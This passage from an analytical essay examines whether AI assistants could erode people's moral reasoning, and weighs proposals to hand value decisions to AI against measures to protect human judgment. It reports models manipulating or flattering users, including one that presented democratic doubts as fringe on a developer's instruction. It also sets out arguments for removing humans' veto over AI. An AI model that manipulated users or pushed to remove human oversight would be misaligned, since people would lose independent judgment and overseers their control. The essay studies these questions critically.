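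This is encouraging, especially since people in Liu, Christian and colleagues' experiments did worse after losing an AI that gave them answers. But the same language model both questioned the participants and graded their discussions, so it may have favored the kind of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues found its scores consistent with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages. A bigger limitation is that the discussion came straight after the chat and was about the same policy, so people may have brought prepared arguments without becoming better at reasoning. A second discussion a month later, on a new subject, would help distinguish better reasoning from preparation.

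*Moving Beyond Review* (2026), the only one of these studies with a delayed test, is less encouraging. It describes a tool that helped students plan and write reflections. Their writing became deeper and better organised while they used the tool, but the gains did not reliably carry over to a later test without it. The AI version was no better than a fixed set of prompts, and students mostly treated it like a worksheet. The researchers think AI might still help over time if students like it enough to keep practising.

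*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites evidence that people get better at spotting flawed reasoning when an AI phrases its explanations as questions. But it also cites studies in which questions made people more engaged without helping them learn more.

When people get help from AI may also matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people had to decide whether a city should accept a $19 million offer. Those who had AI from the start saw more valid arguments, but their own arguments overlapped more with the AI's, and they seemed to think less beyond those arguments. When people had plenty of time and got the AI only near the end, their reasoning was less one-sided than that of people who never had it. At least one of them used it to check for missed points. So an assistant may help more if people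 form their own view first and then use the assistant to criticise it.

### AI as a partner in public debate

Some proposals go beyond preparation by having people deliberate with AI as they would with other citizens. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly, who teaches political science at Stanford, asks what people might lose, as well as gain, if AI systems became partners in democratic deliberation. Pressly thinks researchers have paid too little attention to what it is like to be a citizen and how people learn to be one.

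Being a citizen includes arguing with people who will have to live with the same decision. If a town is deciding whether to close a school, a woman who wants to close it may have to explain herself to a neighbor whose son goes there. A chatbot could give her the neighbor's arguments, perhaps more clearly than he could, but it has no son at the school and she owes it no explanation. Members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion heard from people whose lives the law had affected, and DemocracyNext doubts that a simulation of those people could have had the same effect.

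Defenders of AI partners could accept this and still use them for practice, as Li and colleagues did. Nobody objects to a book because its author won't have to live with the town's decision. A speaker's stake also matters less for some questions. A good argument about whether fish feel pain is useful whoever makes it. And some future AI systems might have a stake in the outcome. Excluding them all because they have no interests would decide in advance whether AI systems can have interests, which is one of the deferred questions.

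The concern about learning to be a citizen is harder to answer, because it applies even if people use AI only for practice. People learn to put up with rude or confused opponents partly by dealing with them. A chatbot that is always polite and never gets tired gives them no such training, and could make their neighbors seem unbearable by comparison. DemocracyNext raises the same concern that software that softens harsh language might leave people less able to cope with conflict.

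The trial by Li and colleagues offers a little evidence against this. Chatbot users reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than did people who had reflected in writing, both before and after the group discussion. But they had spent only seven minutes with a chatbot designed to encourage them to consider the other side. A fairer test would have some people practise with AI for a year while others met a weekly discussion group, and then put both groups in a heated public meeting about something like the school.

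## Would it matter if AI did the reflecting instead of people?

Proposals to make people better at moral reflection assume that people should answer the deferred questions. Some writers would rather have AI answer them. If that worked, losing deliberative capacity might matter no more than losing the habit of doing long division by hand.

### The case for a handoff

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the fullest version of this view in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay he wrote while visiting Forethought. He argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that it should think hard about ethics and change its aims when it finds good arguments rather than preserve the values of the 2020s.

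His reasons are virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution didn't design people to be good, but developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, so he thinks it could become far more compassionate and scrupulous than any human. It could also better answer hard practical questions, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting most of them on competition. And some threats might develop too quickly for humans to respond.

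He doesn't think AI advice would be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions they dislike. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. If AI advised drastic action to help wild animals, he expects most people would ignore it.

He already considers AI models "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people", and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to most presidents' if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But friendliness is weak evidence of virtue. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude sided with users who were having affairs, which was friendly only to those users.

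The essay sets six conditions for a handoff:

- There is strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding aims of its own.
- It is good at philosophy and sometimes reaches moral views that people don't hold.
- It remains willing to revise its values.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- It is intelligent enough for the decisions it takes over.
- It has done well with less important decisions, such as running a company, and there has been a period when people made the important ones in consultation with AI.

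A handoff might happen gradually, as each generation takes over from the last. It might also happen if digital minds gain political rights and eventually outnumber human voters. Even then, Bentham's Bulldog expects some deliberate steps, such as giving AI control of the legal system.

### Would people lose their say?

One objection is that handing these decisions to AI would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that nearly all future minds may be digital and that a human government might ignore their interests, so AI control could leave fewer beings without a say. He also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. He suspects that democracy is valuable mainly because it produces good decisions, since few people think that voters who know nothing about cancer should help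 choose which treatments to develop.

The argument about numbers works only if AI would treat digital minds better than people would. A reader objected on Forethought's site that whoever controlled the AIs could create huge numbers of them to vote as instructed. The author answered that such AIs presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so he wouldn't favor handing over to them. That answer is consistent, but it requires someone to be able to tell virtuous AIs from obedient ones.

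### Would people like the conclusions?

AI might also reach moral conclusions that people find alien. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless someone locks them in. He adds that people have reason to want whatever they would want after reflection, and gives an example similar to Arbital's poisoned orange juice. The comparison is imperfect because the drinker wants to stay alive both before and after she learns about the poison, whereas moral reflection might change what a person ultimately wants.

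Under his proposal, the AI should follow moral truths if there are any. Otherwise, it should seek a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, 50% of people might conclude that total happiness is what counts, 30% that there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% that an extra life makes the world better only if it is good enough. The AI would then decide as if these views held seats in a parliament in those proportions.

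The worry about changed values applies to this fallback too. If AI assistants had shifted people's values in the interim, people might reach different views after reflection, which would change how seats in the imaginary parliament are divided. Handing the reflection to AI avoids this only if there are moral truths for the AI to find, or if ideal reflection would reverse the shift.

### Can AI do philosophy?

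In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that humanity could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He ranks current models above most undergraduates in philosophy but below PhD students. He thinks even AIs that never found the right answers would probably get closer to them than humans would.

One of his plans is an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the graders' own conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve them. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. A reader on Forethought's site thought it far from obvious that they can, and Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the author for a Forethought podcast, doubted that repeated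 self-evaluation would work well enough. Small errors could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95% chance of choosing a successor that was really better, the chance of all ten choices being good would be about 60%, unless later generations caught the mistakes.

In another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would see which did best in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask it about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning in those fields may not be good reasoning in ethics. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that the AIs should also have to get the right answers to philosophical questions that people are already confident about. But late in the interim, people might be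 confident about an answer because their assistants had always given it, and the test would then favor AIs that agreed with the assistants.

### Could anyone tell?

Wei Dai is more pessimistic, because nobody understands what philosophers do well enough to know whether a machine is doing it. His 2019 post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its output forever. It may at some point print the right answer and never change it again, but nobody watching can know that it has.

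Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing arguments, assessing them, and changing how one does both in light of past arguments. Machine learning might capture how people assess arguments, but it would have few examples from which to learn how to propose them, and the third activity happens inside people's heads. Developers might be tempted to train a model to assess arguments and then search for the arguments it scores highest, but Dai sees no reason to be confident that this would end well. A commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with each other and with careful humans. Dai replied that the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

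He later described another difficulty in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*. Philosophers don't agree about what values are, so an AI that was good at philosophy should be uncertain too. It then couldn't be sure that it ought to do what humans want, since any moral truths might require something else. Training an AI to be firmly on the side of humans could therefore teach it to avoid or conceal this line of thought. If Dai is right, the first two conditions for a handoff conflict, because one requires reliable alignment and the other requires willingness to disagree with people about morality.

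One commenter proposed that some systems do philosophical research without acting on it, while others follow instructions. That might ease the conflict, but people would then have to decide what to do with the research.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of good philosophy by default. He thinks the harder problem is getting it to reason in ways that people would endorse. He also thinks people can leave most philosophical questions for later, as they always have, but he makes an exception for the question of what counts as manipulation. A superintelligent AI could predict how a person would answer each version of a question, and people haven't worked out which ways of asking are fair. He thinks it could be an existential catastrophe if AI systematically manipulated people as a result.

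### Dai's exchange with MacAskill

In an online discussion with MacAskill, Dai said that defending people against AI persuasion might require understanding how philosophy works, which could take decades, so humanity might need a very long pause in AI development. MacAskill also favors slowing down, but he thought that extending a pause from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as extending one from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He also wanted to direct AI at such problems early and make sure leaders listened to the results.

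Dai answered that a long pause is worth more if several problems all need solving. He gave an example in which the chance of solving one problem is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). If *x* is the length of the pause in years and there are four independent problems, the chances are:

| Pause | One particular problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
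| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first to the chance of solving a single problem, but slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four. Going from six months to a year adds less than two percentage points in either case. But the formula assumes that the chance of failure takes ten years to halve, and someone who expects AI to speed up this research enormously would reject that assumption.

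Dai's other reply applies more directly to a handoff. He argued that people can judge progress in philosophy only by using their own judgment, and that it may be easier for an AI to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. He asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the AI's results.

Another participant then asked MacAskill whether he thought aligned AI could unintentionally corrupt people's values, and offered him three possible positions:

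- The danger is real, but a long pause is unrealistic, so the best hope is to make AI better at philosophy.
- The danger isn't real, and people would do well if each received a share of the universe and could trade.
- The danger may be real but doesn't matter much, because AI should take over these questions.

MacAskill's replies to Dai don't commit him to any of these. He did want to stop people from developing "extremely partisan AI advisers" that reinforce their existing views, but that is about biased advisers, not ones doing their best to help. The third position would also be hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

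### Taking a moral view on trust

Even if AI gave perfect moral advice, people might lose something by relying on it. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that AI may undermine practical wisdom, the capacity to judge well what to do. Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku find the argument convincing, but they also discuss a critic's question about why people shouldn't just defer to AI, especially if it is superintelligent.

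Philosophers have debated a similar question about human advisers. In a 2009 article, Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor might gain knowledge this way, but says she lacks moral understanding, which requires grasping why something is wrong. Someone with that understanding can explain the reason in her own words, draw the conclusion from it herself and do the same in similar cases.

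Now suppose Eleanor's adviser is an AI. She stops eating meat on its advice, and animals benefit just as much as if she had thought it through. Then a friend offers her oysters, which may not feel anything, and a restaurant offers her meat grown from cells. Both may be acceptable if eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, but the oysters are not if it is wrong to treat any animal as food. Eleanor can't work out what to do, because she accepted the AI's conclusion without having a reason for it. If a software update reversed the AI's advice, she would also have no grounds for objecting.

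Other philosophers defend moral deference. Paulina Sliwa points out that people often sensibly ask friends for moral advice, for example when they suspect they are biased. David Enoch argues that someone who risks wronging others should defer if doing so reduces the risk. On his view, it would be wrong for Eleanor to keep eating meat just so she could reach the answer herself.

Enoch seems right about what Eleanor should do today. Hills gives her a reason to keep asking questions afterwards, and an AI could answer them for as long as she liked. A supporter of handoff might say that she doesn't need to understand the answers, since she can ask the AI about the oysters too, but then she depends on the AI being reliable. Sarah McGrath points out that we can't check a moral expert's judgments the way we can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather. To check the AI, Eleanor would mostly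 have to compare its advice with her own moral judgments, and she has formed very few about animals.

### Who decides when to hand over?

A society considering a handoff would be in Eleanor's position. It would have to decide whether an AI met the six conditions, and which of several competing systems to trust. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people could find out whether an AI had found moral truths, and not merely views it happened to favor, by asking it once they had some assurance that it was good at philosophy. That assurance has to come from human judgment, at least at first.

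He opposes giving humans a permanent veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But people know from his wins that Carlsen is better, so the comparison supports removing the veto only after people have equally good evidence about the AI.

Choosing an adviser on value questions takes less skill than answering them oneself. A patient can pick a good surgeon without being able to operate, and a small group of philosophers and auditors could do most of the testing of an AI adviser. Handing the reflection to AI could therefore still go well even if most people became worse at moral reasoning. But politicians and voters would still have to decide which experts to believe and when the evidence was good enough. If they accepted whatever sounded sensible, as many people seem to do with AI moral advice, they might hand over too early and choose the system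 they already used.

A short interim would help, because people who had learned to reason without AI could still do the testing. But waiting for strong evidence of alignment could make the interim longer, which would make it more likely that the testers will have grown up with AI.

Human judgment would also matter after a handoff if people wanted to be able to reverse it. Bentham's Bulldog says an early handoff should ideally include a legal process for humans to take back control. People could use that process wisely only if they could still recognise that something had gone wrong.

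So supporters of handoff have good reason to worry about weakened deliberative capacity, at least until the handoff is complete. If there are moral truths that AI can find, they have less reason to worry about changed values, as long as the changes don't lead people to choose the wrong system.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) describes a more limited plan, in which AIs would take over nearly all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making their successors safe, but humans would keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth. The post's guess is that, with a good start and perhaps a month's lead over other dangers, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. People would still have to answer the deferred questions, but after AI had taken over much of the other difficult thinking.

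## What could protect people's judgment during a long transition?

If people are to answer the deferred questions themselves, their judgment has to stay sound until then. Proposals to protect it range from a new division of labor between people and machines to a chatbot that asks for the user's opinion before giving its own. Most of them address the third premise of the worry, that AI will change people's values or weaken their ability to reflect.

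### Letting AI compete while people think

Paul Christiano has made the most developed proposal, which is to "decouple" deliberation from competition so that what people finally decide doesn't depend on what they had to do to win. In his distinction, deliberation is people working out what they want and learning from each other, while competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition changes the people who take part by rewarding them for adopting whichever beliefs spread best and for handing decisions to whichever AI is ready first.

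Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals who disagree about what humanity should do with other solar systems. They could stop competing until they agree, but then each would have to give up any economic growth that might bring an advantage later. Decoupling would let the competition continue without them:

1. Alice and Bob each have an AI that reliably does what its owner intends.
2. The AIs earn money, keep their owners safe and build up influence that could later serve almost any goal.
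3. Alice and Bob live fairly ordinary lives and think about their values at a human pace.
4. Once they have decided what they want, they tell their AIs how to use the influence.

Alice doesn't need to know her ultimate values before step 2, because money and safety are useful for nearly any ideal. Her AI therefore has a minimal target. Christiano imagined people having ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps a generation, though he later said this might not be realistic.

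The plan requires AI that is aligned and about as capable as its rivals. Protecting people from persuasion would also hurt anyone who can afford advertisements or whose opinions sound best in a heated argument, and Christiano expects these people to resist.

Decoupling protects Alice from Bob's AI much better than it protects her from her own. If she spends those ten years asking her assistant what fairness requires, she could end up like the town councillor, even if the assistant defends her well against everyone else.

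### Persuasion gets through

Christiano concedes that persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice has to talk to Bob to learn from him, and every conversation gives him a chance to manipulate her. They could deliberate separately, but then they would learn nothing from each other and might not trust each other when they met again. They could also agree not to use certain kinds of manipulation. Christiano expects this to be messy and says he has no clean answer.

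Wei Dai pressed Christiano on how a defense would work. Suppose an attacker tells his AI to talk to Christiano for as long as it takes to convert him to some moral theory, while sounding like a normal friend. Dai imagined a filter that compares each message with what the sender would naturally say. If Dai changed his mind for good reasons, his own AI might warn him that telling Christiano would make him look compromised, so moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would think.

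Christiano's idea was to judge a message by its effects. He thinks recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker's AI picks a message because it predicts the message will mislead someone, an equally good AI helping that person can make the same prediction.

He also sketched a mathematical version. Suppose Alice's AI is estimating how much weight, from 0 to 100, she would give to wild animals after ideal reflection. It can't observe this, so it uses what she says as evidence. She says 50. Then Bob sends her an essay, and her AI predicts that the essay would raise her answer by 20 points whether or not its conclusion was right. If she now says 70, the AI keeps its estimate at 50, because her answer gives it no new information. As long as her AI has all the information Bob's AI has, Bob can't push its estimate in a direction he could have predicted.

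This protects the AI's estimate but not Alice, who now believes the essay. Her AI would have to choose between what she says and its estimate of what she would have said.

The argument also requires a way to tell when an essay should change Alice's mind. Dai's attacker might use a philosophical mistake that neither Alice nor her AI can detect. Or he might draft several honest messages and send only the most persuasive one, so her AI never sees the others. Christiano thinks her AI would notice after a few such messages that the errors all favored the same side, but a sincere friend's arguments would usually favor one side too.

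Christiano also replied that he didn't expect people to do much moral deliberation during the dangerous period, so they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. His main worry was that people would keep arguing online instead of waiting, and would tell their AIs not to protect them. The usage data supports this worry, since many people already take moral questions to a chatbot every week.

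### Instructions that run out, and groups that drift

Another participant pointed out that Alice may not know what she intends. Bob's AI might offer her a peace treaty if she promises that digital minds will never own property. Her AI would have to ask her before answering, and she would have to rush a decision she had put off. New technology and arms races would keep producing such cases, and the participant expected people to be overwhelmed unless something limited the competition.

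Christiano discusses the related problem of people having to bargain before they are ready. He suggests that they might quickly make a minimal agreement, for example to divide resources later according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who had won. He calls such ideas "pretty weird". This example would also rely on an AI's prediction of their values.

A different objection is that competition keeps people's beliefs realistic, and AI could remove that pressure. A company that misunderstands its customers goes bankrupt, but a community whose AI guarantees its safety and income could hold false beliefs forever. Christiano raised this problem himself and said it was "a bit scary" to rely on waiting for people to come to their senses.

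Dai thinks it could be much worse than that. In his account, the European Enlightenment's habits of reasoning spread largely because societies without them risked conquest or poverty. People also use beliefs, like clothes, to show which group they belong to, so without outside pressure their standards of reasoning might drift as fashions do. Someone else in the thread asked what would still motivate people to think and argue well once AI had taken over the competition for jobs and status.

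Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent decline, and that violence and insecure property seem essential to many cases of societies going backwards. Decoupling would remove both. He guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Competition might halve the first loss. Dai put the total "easily" above 50%. Neither had data, but even Christiano's lower guess led him to rank bad deliberation as comparable in importance to AI alignment, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

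His main fear was that people would lock in a bad view before they could grow out of it. He therefore leaned toward restricting some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, such as telling an AI never to let its user change their mind. This seems a sensible addition to any plan for deferring value questions, because it has few downsides and requires people to judge only which commitments are too permanent, not which views are bad.

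### Changing the product

Developers could take simpler steps now, such as having an assistant ask what the user thinks before it answers. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose ingredients that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice first, and others had to wait for the suggestion or click to see it. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

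Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The Tennessee students who ignored a tutor that wouldn't give answers may have disliked it too. The designs also mostly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. A company that adds this kind of friction could lose users to one that doesn't, so such friction is more likely to last as an industry standard or a setting people choose. Many might choose it, since few of the people whose chat histories Cheng and colleagues analysed leaned toward having AI tell them what to do.

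Another proposal is to train models on what users approve of later, since users give above-average ratings to many conversations that could undermine their judgment. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchases had turned out. Real people who used these assistants reached their goals more often and were more satisfied than people who used assistants trained on immediate ratings. So users may accept a more candid assistant if they can see the results.

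Delayed approval is a good way to catch advice that people regret, but not advice that changed what they would regret. Someone who took moral advice a year ago would judge it by values that the advice may have altered, as Nadia did with flattery. A shopper judging a television doesn't have this problem, because she soon finds out whether it has the feature she wanted, and her reasons for wanting it haven't changed.

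Developers can also test for manipulation before releasing a model. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework in September 2025. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks that April, leaving it to usage rules and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A test can reveal a model that is unusually good at changing minds within an hour, but is much less likely to reveal a slight slant across thousands of answers, or a model that, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, misbehaves only with the few users who reward it.

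### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contains the more detailed commitments. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should be wary of promoting its own views and should favor "independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Anthropic's reason is close to the worry about shared values. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants to avoid excessive dependence and "a homogenization of views".

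These rules cover what Claude itself asserts. Whether it should help a user persuade somebody else depends on separate principles about avoiding harm, and it may write a one-sided essay on request. If Claude follows them, the rules therefore protect people more from their own assistant than from assistants used by others.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made human agency one of its five core values. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on the difference between what people ask for and what they would want after more thought. A model that aims for immediate approval fails its users, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for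 theirs. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

That rule would stop an ordinary assistant from acting like a small version of coherent extrapolated volition. It would also require Alice's AI to respect what she says after reading Bob's essay, even if it thinks the essay misled her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change. A company building on OpenAI's models might therefore be able to offer an assistant that does little to encourage independence.

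Edelman and colleagues object more generally that rules in ordinary language don't define what a value is, so a model has to guess how a vague principle applies to a new case. They would prefer a structured record of why people hold their values, which could help a system distinguish a change in values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure. For example, a woman who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious or may be giving in to her family, and her choices alone don't show which. They acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical.

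Both companies have to decide which influences are acceptable, though neither wants to dictate people's values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. But someone at the company still has to decide whether a reply supports a user's agency or steers her. Publishing the rules is better than keeping them secret because outsiders can object, but they still don't get to decide what the rules are.

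### Does anyone check?

Several groups measure how well models follow these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results from March 2026, before the latest revision. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec and had another OpenAI model grade the answers. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The prompts were simple everyday requests, with few for each rule, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

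Outside tests suggest that models can follow rules on manipulation less reliably than they follow their rules on average. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but did worse on some key rules, including the one against political manipulation. In another audit, researchers split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and had an AI try to make models break them in conversations of up to 30 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule being tested in 15% of these conversations, and the later Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 2%. When the same researchers tested OpenAI's rules, GPT-5.1 followed a developer's instruction to present doubts about democracy as a fringe view. When the user objected to being manipulated, the model replied that it couldn't turn the instruction off.

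In a benchmark test, earlier AI models showed low to moderate support for human agency overall. Claude models tended to do best, but they were the worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. This may reflect a conflict between being honest and leaving users' values alone. Anthropic wants Claude to say things people would rather not hear, and an assistant that honestly tells a user her plan is cruel is also trying to change what she cares about.

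All of these audits grade what a model writes. They don't measure whether its users become more independent or more alike, which the companies could study with the records they already have. They could publish yearly figures on how often the same users ask for verdicts, or let outside researchers compute them. Either would mean some loss of privacy for users and some embarrassment for the companies.

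### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, makes some manipulation by AI illegal. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
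- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The separate ban on exploiting children's vulnerability also protects people who are vulnerable because of old age, disability or their social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but several governments missed the deadline for naming those authorities. No penalty for manipulation under Article 5 seems to have become public.

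A chatbot that frightened an elderly man into emptying his bank account would clearly meet the Act's conditions. The case of the man whose assistant presented family obligations as burdens would have trouble meeting any of them. The slant might be an accident of training, so it would be hard to call it purposeful. He could still make informed decisions in the ordinary sense. Nobody could show that he would otherwise have moved closer to his parents. A court would probably not count caring less about them as significant harm, since the Act's introductory text mentions physical health, psychological health and financial interests.

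The same text says that harm may accumulate over time and that a company need not have intended it. Slow influence is therefore not automatically outside the law, and a regulator might use it against a companion app that gradually made users so dependent that they became ill. Extending the law to cover changes in values would be risky. A ban on AI influence that alters what people care about would also cover sermons and novels produced by an AI, and it would let officials decide which moral arguments citizens may hear. Article 5 is more useful against crude forms of what premise 3 describes, with courts deciding what counts as manipulation, than against the forms that matter most for deferral.

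### Measures outside the technology

Societies can also protect people's judgment without changing AI systems. Each measure has drawbacks and gives someone the power to decide which influences are acceptable.

| Measure | Main cost | Who would decide what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions kept free of AI | Slower and sometimes worse decisions | Each institution, or the legislature that makes its rules |
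| Several different AI systems | Duplicated work and rivalry for users' approval | Users, with competition regulators |
| Civic education | School time and trained teachers | Education ministries and teachers |
| Long-run monitoring | Regular tests without AI | Whoever writes and scores the tests |
| A shorter interim | Less time to reflect | Whoever can declare the questions settled |

Courts offer a precedent for **AI-free institutions**. England and Wales made it a crime in 2015 for jurors to research their case online, because a trial depends on jurors judging the same evidence. A citizens' assembly could likewise ban assistants from its discussions while letting members use them for translation. This would preserve some practice at deliberating, which would help with the capacity part of premise 3. It would do less about changed values, since members would arrive with whatever views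 they had formed at home. Communities that avoid AI altogether would help more with changed values, because everyone else could see what people think without AI. But governments could hardly order people to live this way for the sake of comparison.

**Having many different AI systems** would make it harder for any one company to determine what people end up valuing, which weakens the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a user who consults many AIs, each misaligned in a different way, can do as well as with one perfectly aligned AI. Roughly, this works if some weighted mix of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's own.

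Suppose a user is at 0.4 on the earlier scale, where 0 stands for duty and 1 for personal freedom. If one assistant leans to 0.3 and another to 0.7, giving the first three quarters of the weight yields exactly 0.4. If the assistants lean to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, no weighting can yield 0.4. The six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people in very similar ways, so today's market may be closer to the second case. The theoretical model also assumes that the user weighs evidence perfectly and that her own goals stay fixed, which is what is in doubt. Variety would help more if it came from developers in different cultures, or from public institutions that don't need users' approval to survive.

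**Civic education** could teach people how AI persuades and give them practice at reasoning without it. Warnings helped people resist persuasive chatbots but not biased writing assistants, so lessons would have to include drafting one's own opinion before opening the assistant. This addresses premise 1, that people will reflect well later, and premise 3. It would also reach children, whom rules for minors protect only from more obvious dangers. The drawback is that a ministry that decides how children learn to resist influence would itself have a strong influence on them.

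**Monitoring** would show whether premise 3 is true while there is still time to act, though it would not prevent a decline by itself. The OECD has tested the reading, mathematics and science of 15-year-olds since 2000, and a similar program could test how well adults weigh reasons and answer objections without AI. Each round would need only about 1,570 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a tenth of a standard deviation between two rounds. Such tests couldn't show that AI had caused a decline, and people would disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. But a baseline would be inexpensive to collect now, and it can't be collected once most adults have grown up with AI. Monitoring is therefore among the best of these measures in value for money, even for someone who thinks the worry is exaggerated.

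**Shortening the interim** is the only measure that directly targets premise 2. If damage builds up year by year, resolving the deferred questions sooner leaves less time for it. But a deadline would push people to rely on AI for more of the thinking, and would cut into the time that deferral is meant to provide. The distant future also gives little reason to hurry, since Christiano estimates that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of its value. It might be better to shorten only the most dangerous part, by quickly reaching a world safe enough that nobody needs to compete for influence over other people's minds, and then to take as long as the questions require.
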